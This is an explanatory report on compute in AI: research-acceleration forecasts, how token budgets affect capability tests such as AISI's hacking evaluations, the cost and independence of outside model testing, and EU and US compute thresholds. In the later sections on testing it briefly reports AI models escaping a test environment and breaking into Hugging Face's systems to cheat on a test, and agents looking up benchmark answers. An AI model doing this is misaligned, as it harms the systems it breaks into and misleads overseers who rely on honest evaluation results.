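The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models research effort as research taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. Taste is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Because the two are multiplied, enough taste can make up for any shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into this model, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone led to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

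The project has since shortened its own forecasts, mainly because of METR's study of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of that acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

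These forecasts have changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow it further. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo still gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

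The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence that AI already helps research, but it is little evidence about whether chips will limit progress later. In the production function, a pace of 1.7 requires 2.9 times as much research labour if ρ is 0, 3.1 times if it is −0.2 and 3.3 times if it is −0.4. All three values of ρ fit the evidence about equally well, but they imply very different paces of progress once labour has grown a thousandfold.

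### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. If compute is the bottleneck, extra labour will achieve little unless a team also gets extra compute. They suggest using AI labour because the trial would be expensive with human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

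Doubling the labour would be enough to detect an elasticity near zero, because the extra labour would then achieve nothing. But it could hardly distinguish Epoch AI's position from Davidson's. In the production function, doubling labour raises the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0, a difference too small for any manager to judge or for most trials to detect. With a thousand times the labour, the predicted pace is 4.9 times the original in the first case and 32 times in the second. Only AI agents could supply that much labour at an affordable cost, so the decisive trial would have to take place at a company with a very large stock of chips. The company would also have to test the teams' discoveries in models of several sizes, including some near the frontier, to find out whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

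## How much compute a capability test needs: experiments by the UK AI Security Institute

Safety tests also take compute, and their results depend on how much the tester allows. An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the output and deciding what to try next, and every step uses tokens. The test ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches its token budget. If the agent reaches the budget while still making progress, the tester records a failure, though a larger budget might have led to a success.

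Until recently this rarely mattered, because agents soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this changed around November 2025. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented hacking tests that AISI and the company Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. In AISI's tests, which went up to 50 million tokens per attempt, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

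This steady rise comes from averaging over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for any one task varies fairly little between successful attempts. Its chance of success on that task therefore climbs from low to high over a narrow range of budgets. This range differs between tasks, so the average success rate rises steadily as the budget grows. A model's capability depends on how much compute it can use, and a test with a fixed budget measures it only at that budget.

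### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million. If a task takes at least 5 million tokens because each step builds on the one before, all ten short attempts will fail. But suppose an agent solves a task within 1 million tokens one time in five, when it happens to start with the right idea. Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, while a single long attempt may use all its tokens on a wrong idea.

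McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared the two approaches for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each answer whether it was right.

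The table shows the average gain when the budget for a single attempt rises from the top of the usual range to the study's limit. The last two columns compare using that full budget on one attempt with splitting it among ten attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
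| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

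On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools on this benchmark, and AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Splitting the budget across ten answers helped a great deal, but the gain depends on someone being able to pick out the best one. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it comes from only twelve problems.

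Picking the right answer is also difficult in long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify that answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer again added 25 points if it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it was not. A hacker gets this feedback because an attack either works or fails. Someone who relies on a model's advice about a biological weapon has no quick check, so the gains in hacking tests may not carry over.

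The gains in software are smaller than the roughly 25% that AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported for the same two benchmarks in July 2026 because the two measurements start from different token budgets. AISI's figure covers the increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts from the most generous budgets in common use. The strictest limits in common use work out at under 1 million tokens on both benchmarks, so a tester who adopts them would miss most of the gain. Readers usually can't tell which limits a test used. Of the 61 model reports, leaderboards and papers that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget.

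### Larger budgets in hacking tests

AISI's own suite has 71 narrow hacking tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and some of these took up to 50 million. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds. AISI also built a much longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

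AISI converted the results on the narrow tasks into 80% time horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar effect in separate tests by Lyptus Research. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

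The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. But progress had also sped up at a constant budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in February 2026 the estimated doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, also measured with the 2.5-million-token limit.

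AISI attributes the steeper trend to newer models getting more out of extra compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* only partly supports this. It finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The AISI data are also mixed. Newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, but hardly more on the other three benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues made the comparison. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A fixed budget can understate newer models' capabilities even if their gain per token has not changed, because they keep improving after older ones have levelled off.

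### Human working time and tokens

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relation is roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

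AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. By the formula, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but these figures suggest a factor of about a thousand. AISI described the underlying analysis as forthcoming when it published the figures.

The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, provides a rough check. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, the formula gives 8 to 20 million for a 20-hour task. A line through the round figures, counting a week as 40 working hours, gives about 270 million. The smallest budget with which any model succeeded was about 30 million tokens, much closer to the formula's estimate. One task is little evidence, and a tester should allow more than the formula gives anyway, because it describes the successes that used the fewest tokens.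 On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for safety. But agents also fail at them for other reasons. If running out of tokens were the only cause, then by AISI's formula, 20 times the budget should have lengthened the frontier time horizon at least 20-fold. It grew only sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks must also have been too hard for the models to complete reliably.

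### What a failed test tells a safety team

Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model succeeds at a set of dangerous tasks 20% of the time. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The developer would then add safeguards after the larger test but not after the smaller one. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails on a small budget might succeed on a larger one.

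AISI wants to find what it calls minimum informative budgets, large enough that a further increase no longer brings new tasks within the model's reach. Testing with such budgets is expensive, mainly because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Smaller tests can provide some of the information. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those are the tasks a safety team most needs to know about.

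One objection to very large budgets is that a test should reflect what attackers can afford. If only a government could pay for an attack, safeguards against ordinary criminals might be unnecessary. McFadyen and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they think results at small budgets are informative about attackers with few resources. But almost anyone could afford the budgets in AISI's experiments. In March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The objection is stronger against budgets of billions of tokens.

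The right compute budget also depends on the threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold, for novel weapons, concerns teams with millions of dollars. A test for the second threshold should allow far more compute per task, because such a team could easily pay for it.

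Attackers will also compare the cost of using a model with the cost of alternatives. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems are using more tokens. They may be taking on larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less attractive compared with hiring an expert. AISI's formula suggests that token use grows no faster than the time a person would need, so a longer attack would cost more in total, but AI would not necessarily lose its price advantage.

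High cost is not a lasting reason to leave large compute budgets out of a capability test, because prices are falling. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 13-fold a year for reasoning, mathematics and science. At that rate, a result that takes 20 times a tester's budget today would fit within it after about 14 months. The estimate doesn't cover hacking, but even a much slower decline would matter for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot withdraw it when attacks become cheap.

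### Ways to report a score against spending

In July 2026, METR published a note comparing ways to report model performance that depends on spending. Evaluators usually fix the budget and report the score. A fixed budget can be useful for comparing models even when it is too small to show their full ability. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token limit for one analysis because success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons.

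For a worst-case estimate, a tester can report the score at which extra spending stops helping much. This works only if the score levels off as spending rises, which it had not done in AISI's narrow hacking tests. A tester who cares about affordability can instead choose a dangerous success rate and report the cost of reaching it. That cost can't be measured if the model never reaches the rate, but this approach addresses the objection about attackers' budgets most directly. Irregular's version is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

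METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount to spend. On most current tasks, METR expects agents to do better at low budgets and people to do better at high ones. If an agent beats an expert when each has $1,000 but loses when each has $10,000, its expenditure horizon is between the two. The measure doesn't work when agents win at every budget, because there is then no largest budget to report.

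Drawing the whole curve avoids choosing one of these numbers, but METR warns that the curve can depend on how testers measure it. An agent may plan differently depending on its budget, as a person does when given a week for a project instead of a day. If testers run one long attempt and record its progress at each point, they may underestimate what the agent could do with a small budget it knew about in advance.

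### When a new test is due

Developers also have to decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured this change by effective compute. It required tests after every fourfold increase, including during training, and at least every three months to catch improvements in post-training and tools. The tests needed a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a further sixfold increase could make a model dangerous.

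The margin proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 the tests in one area had not been designed to establish it, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Both that version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold increase as the definition of a "notably more capable" model, which needed a full assessment.

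Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the timing rules in version 3.4, which took effect that July, contain no multiple of compute. Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it uses a model only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. One of the policy's warning signs is a doubling of the pace of progress that AI research automation could plausibly explain. The policy uses effective compute to illustrate this doubling. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, twice the pace would mean 81-fold growth.

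OpenAI and Google DeepMind also first tied testing to increases in compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase in effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Both companies moved away from fixed multiples in 2025. OpenAI's April revision covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. In its February revision, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly and to run further tests when a model shows an exceptional jump in capabilities.

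If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold trigger would have required testing only about every seven months. It also had the advantage that a developer could estimate before a training run whether the resulting model would need tests. Its main weakness is that it ignores compute at the time of use. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a fourfold increase in effective compute lengthens a model's time horizon about 1.9-fold. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold, about as much as three fourfold increases in effective compute would. These figures come from different tasks and success rates, but they suggest that cheaper tokens can change what users get from a model more than the training increase that once required new tests.

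Triggers based on a company's judgement can take this into account, but that judgement depends on test results, which depend on the token budget. If a company compared an old and a new model only at a small budget, it could miss much of the new model's advantage and conclude that no further analysis was needed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same rules across a wide range of budgets.

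## Who can afford to test a frontier model: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and outside evaluators

Few testers outside the AI companies can afford to compare models across a wide range of token budgets. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton University, is the most detailed public record of what agent tests cost. Its first round cost about $40,000, for which agents built on 9 models made 21,730 attempts at tasks from 9 benchmarks (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

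The average attempt cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens, about 0.2% of the 50 million that AISI allowed in its hacking tests. If every attempt had cost $10, which is what AISI's attempts cost on average at that limit, the round would have cost about $217,000.

### Where the money goes

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compares the cost of single runs on HAL. In each run, one agent tries every task in a benchmark once.

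| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

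Token prices explain part of the spread. In September 2025, a million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 but only $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For a million tokens of output, Opus charged $75 and Flash $0.40. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can matter just as much. Princeton University's *o3 Medium (April 2025)* reports that the $2,829 run, OpenAI's o3 on GAIA, used HAL's general-purpose scaffold and answered 28% of the questions correctly. With a scaffold designed for web research, o3 cost $136 and answered 33%. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% with a scaffold that cost $1,577 to run and 37% with one that cost $246. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore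 has to pay for runs with several scaffolds, because price doesn't reliably predict which will work best.

In 21 of 36 comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. This is consistent with AISI's finding that recent models benefit from much larger budgets, because HAL's models came out before the change that AISI dates to around November 2025, and the higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

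Repeated runs multiply all these costs. An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run gives an uncertain score, but Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most combinations. In Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the EvalEval Coalition cites a customer-service test on which agents scored 60% in a single run but only 25% when they had to succeed at a task eight times out of eight to get credit. Running HAL's whole first round eight times would cost about $320,000. The HAL team has since stopped adding new models so that it can study reliability, according to Princeton University's *HAL*.

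Grading can also be expensive when a task has no single right answer. PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. When the agent is OpenAI's o1, model use costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A cheap grader adds $1,320 to that total, and the chips the agent uses add a few hundred dollars more. Using o1 as the grader would cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice the cost of using it as the agent.

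Cheap automatic grading could underestimate an agent's abilities by enough to hide a dangerous capability. On CORE-Bench, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% when graded automatically and 95.5% after people checked the results by hand.

### What $171,000 buys

Hugging Face puts a full PaperBench evaluation at about $9,500. Running it three times on each of six models, a modest design for a published comparison, would cost

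$9,500 × 3 × 6 = $171,000

The $171,000 for this single benchmark is more than four times the cost of HAL's first round, but it is very little for a large developer. At the rental prices used earlier, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it would rent 100,000 chips for about 35 to 70 minutes.

Academic groups have much less to spend. Hugging Face notes that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Spending limits set by model providers may also delay groups that have the money. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month at its highest customer tier, so one PaperBench run at o1's cost would have needed special approval or a second month.

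A national institute could easily afford one such study, but it has to test new models as they appear for several kinds of danger. Running a $9,500 test three times costs $28,500, so running twenty such tests three times each would cost $570,000 per new model.

Falling prices help testers less than they seem to. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% for $412, and Opus 4.5 later scored 78% for $87. The Princeton team then declared the benchmark solved. Testers need harder tasks to evaluate the next model, and those usually take longer and use more tokens.

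### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Question-and-answer tests were once expensive too. HELM, a large suite from 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 for each commercial model. Researchers then found they could cut its compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For another test, with 14,000 questions, 100 questions were enough to estimate scores with an error of about 2%.

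These cuts worked because the tests had thousands of short questions, many of which measured almost the same thing. An agent benchmark often has only 50 to 300 tasks, so it has far less repetition to remove. Each remaining task still requires a long run with an uncertain result. A subset of tasks that predicts the full score well with one scaffold may also predict it badly with another.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. If a fraction p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

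p × (1 − p)

A task gives the most information when 50% of agents solve it. A task that only 5% solve gives about a fifth as much, because nearly every agent gets the same result. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2-fold to 3.5-fold reduction. It would save about $450 of the roughly $800 it costs to run a typical agent across the benchmarks.

The shorter tests preserve rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga tested the best selection methods on scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks, they still ordered 90% of pairs of agents correctly but explained only 65% of the variation in the agents' full scores. He advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability.

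This is a serious limitation for safety testing because a safety team needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, which can't be determined from its rank among other models. The filter also discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, where a new capability would first appear. It needs full results from at least five to ten agents to work, and a large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks useless. Short tests are better for deciding which models need a full evaluation than for replacing that evaluation.

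Some tests can hardly be shortened because the agent has to train models. MLE-Bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions and gives an agent 24 hours on one chip for each. One pass takes 1,800 chip-hours and costs about $5,500, including model use. Tests like this matter for judging whether AI could automate AI research.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some outside testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that developers were giving them days with a new model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Larger tests were also becoming too expensive to build and run.

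These limits make one another worse. A PaperBench attempt takes 12 hours of chip time, so three runs of 20 papers take 720 hours, or 30 days if a tester does them one after another. Finishing in five days requires running six attempts at once, which a shared cap may not allow. Caps can also make a model look less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found that when an agent reaches a usage limit and fails without reporting the error, the testing software records a wrong answer.

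Compute is only part of the cost of a new test. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, twenty vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on the benchmark.

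More testing time just before release would also come too late for some dangers. That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. Outside evaluators would then need access to unfinished models and would probably have to test each one several times.

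### What public institutes have

Britain's AISI has published much larger experiments than most academic groups could afford. Its full hacking evaluation takes 535 runs at about $10 each, or roughly $5,000 per model, which suggests that token costs alone would not stop a national institute from running serious tests. Designing tasks, checking results and getting enough time with each model may be harder than paying for tokens.

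The American centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looks weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Congress may establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) had reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to do so.

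The centre also works with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the AI company Scale developed to test for chemistry risks. Such partnerships save a small agency some of the work of building tests, but they also give a company influence over what the government measures.

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the AI safety unit had about 40 people, and limited staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act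 Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU AI Office began by requesting information from developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Reading a developer's documents is much cheaper than repeating its tests, but it leaves important choices, such as the token budget, to the developer. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions.

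### Sharing results and public compute

Developers, universities and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same test. Hugging Face proposes that they publish detailed records in a common format, so that the next group can spend its money on something new. It claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic, since using a result twice halves its cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter already saves about as much.

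Sharing records can also expose benchmark answers. Some of HAL's agents found answers on Hugging Face while working on the tasks, and the OpenAI models that broke into the site did so to cheat on a test. HAL encrypts its records to keep automated programs from collecting them, but this makes the records harder to reuse. Records from testing models on biological weapons or hacking may be too dangerous to publish.

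Old results can be misleading. Together AI, which hosts open models, replaced one version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name, so tests from before and after the change covered different models. Reusing results can also spread errors. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on runs with a benchmark's official scaffold before they discovered that the scaffold contained examples from the test.

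Governments could pay for chips instead. Testers could use these chips for tests in which agents train models, and to run models whose parameters anyone can download. They could not use them to run a closed model, because its developer keeps the parameters. To test a closed model, governments would have to pay for tokens from the developer, or the developer would have to agree to install the model elsewhere.

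Governments can also supply test material. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the American standards agency that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Developers cannot train for the test if they have never seen the data, but the agency will need new data as models improve.

### Does it matter who pays?

Developers could cover the cost most easily, since they already own or rent the chips. OpenAI and Google have given HAL free use of their models. A law could also require developers to reserve compute for safety work.

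Free use of a model can distort a comparison even if nobody tries to influence the result, because testers will run more tests on models that cost them nothing. The large gap in HAL's first round involved an Anthropic model, while OpenAI had supplied credits for its own. Anthropic's high prices are enough to explain that gap, and HAL publishes its costs and funders, so readers can judge for themselves. A tester that depended on one developer for most of its budget would have a stronger reason to avoid offending that developer.

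A tester that paid its own costs would still not be independent, because the developer also controls access to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies provide access voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows and limited connections to this dependence. A developer can punish an unwelcome report by denying the tester access to its next model.

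Public funding can bring political pressure instead. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a damaging test result either.

If all developers paid into a common fund and a separate body chose the testers, no tester would depend on a single company for money. Testers would still need a right of access that a developer could not withdraw after a bad report. The European AI Office already has legal powers to obtain access, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. But the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, so it can probably test only a few models thoroughly and will have to rely on the developers'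 own evidence for the rest.

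## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The European AI Office's safety unit is too small to examine every model closely, so it depends on the law to limit which models need close examination. European and American lawmakers have mostly done this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* calls this the most common way for laws to define frontier models. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order set it at 10²⁶, and later state laws kept that figure. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs $10 million to $20 million, and one at the American threshold costs $100 million to $200 million.

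### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator that wants to act before a dangerous model reaches the public needs a measurement it can get early. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but can test the model only after some training.

Heim and Koessler see other practical advantages in compute thresholds. A cloud company can confirm how much chip time a customer used without revealing the model's design. Evasion is partly self-defeating, because a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a developer that can pay for a very large training run can pay for safety tests too, while universities and small companies stay below the threshold without asking for an exemption.

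Training compute is more loosely linked to capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but that particular skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, though a nearly correct sum is still wrong. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a larger model will be better without knowing what it will be able to do, which is a reason to examine every very large model closely.

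Heim and Koessler argue that compute should mainly determine which models get closer scrutiny. In their view, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. They would accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

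*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the model developer Cohere, disputes both steps in the case for compute thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Cleaner data, better post-training and new architectures can all improve a model with little or no extra compute. How much harm the model does depends on factors that compute doesn't measure, such as where people use it and what safeguards it has. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which rests on a clear and well-documented link between weight and harm.

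In one of its examples, Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to how well models perform, although Meta made up for part of the difference in size by training its small model on far more text per parameter. Neither model reached 10²⁵ FLOP, however, and the case for a threshold would be weakened more by a model below the legal line beating a model of the same generation above it.

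Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That was plausible for 10²⁶ but wrong for 10²⁵, which Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 had passed the year before.

Cohere asks lawmakers to update their thresholds, combine them with other measures and define how to count operations. Heim and Koessler agree with most of this, but differ with Cohere on how much damage a crude threshold does in the meantime. Cohere expects developers to game the thresholds and regulators to waste effort on large but harmless models. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* offers a precedent for the gaming. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. A training run is harder to split than a payment, but a developer may have considerable freedom to decide which operations belong to it.

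### The European presumption

The AI Act classifies models in two steps. For the first, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that do only one narrow job well, such as transcribing speech, are excepted. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy.

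The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider has additional duties to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Releasing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

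A provider has to estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number of FLOP to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested similar timing, with notification once a developer commits resources to pre-training.

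A provider can argue that its model is an exception when it notifies the Commission. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk that somebody has to keep managing. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

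This exception should become more useful over time, because the European Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was clearly among the most advanced in 2023, but a provider that used the same amount of compute and ordinary methods in 2026 would have a good case that its model was not.

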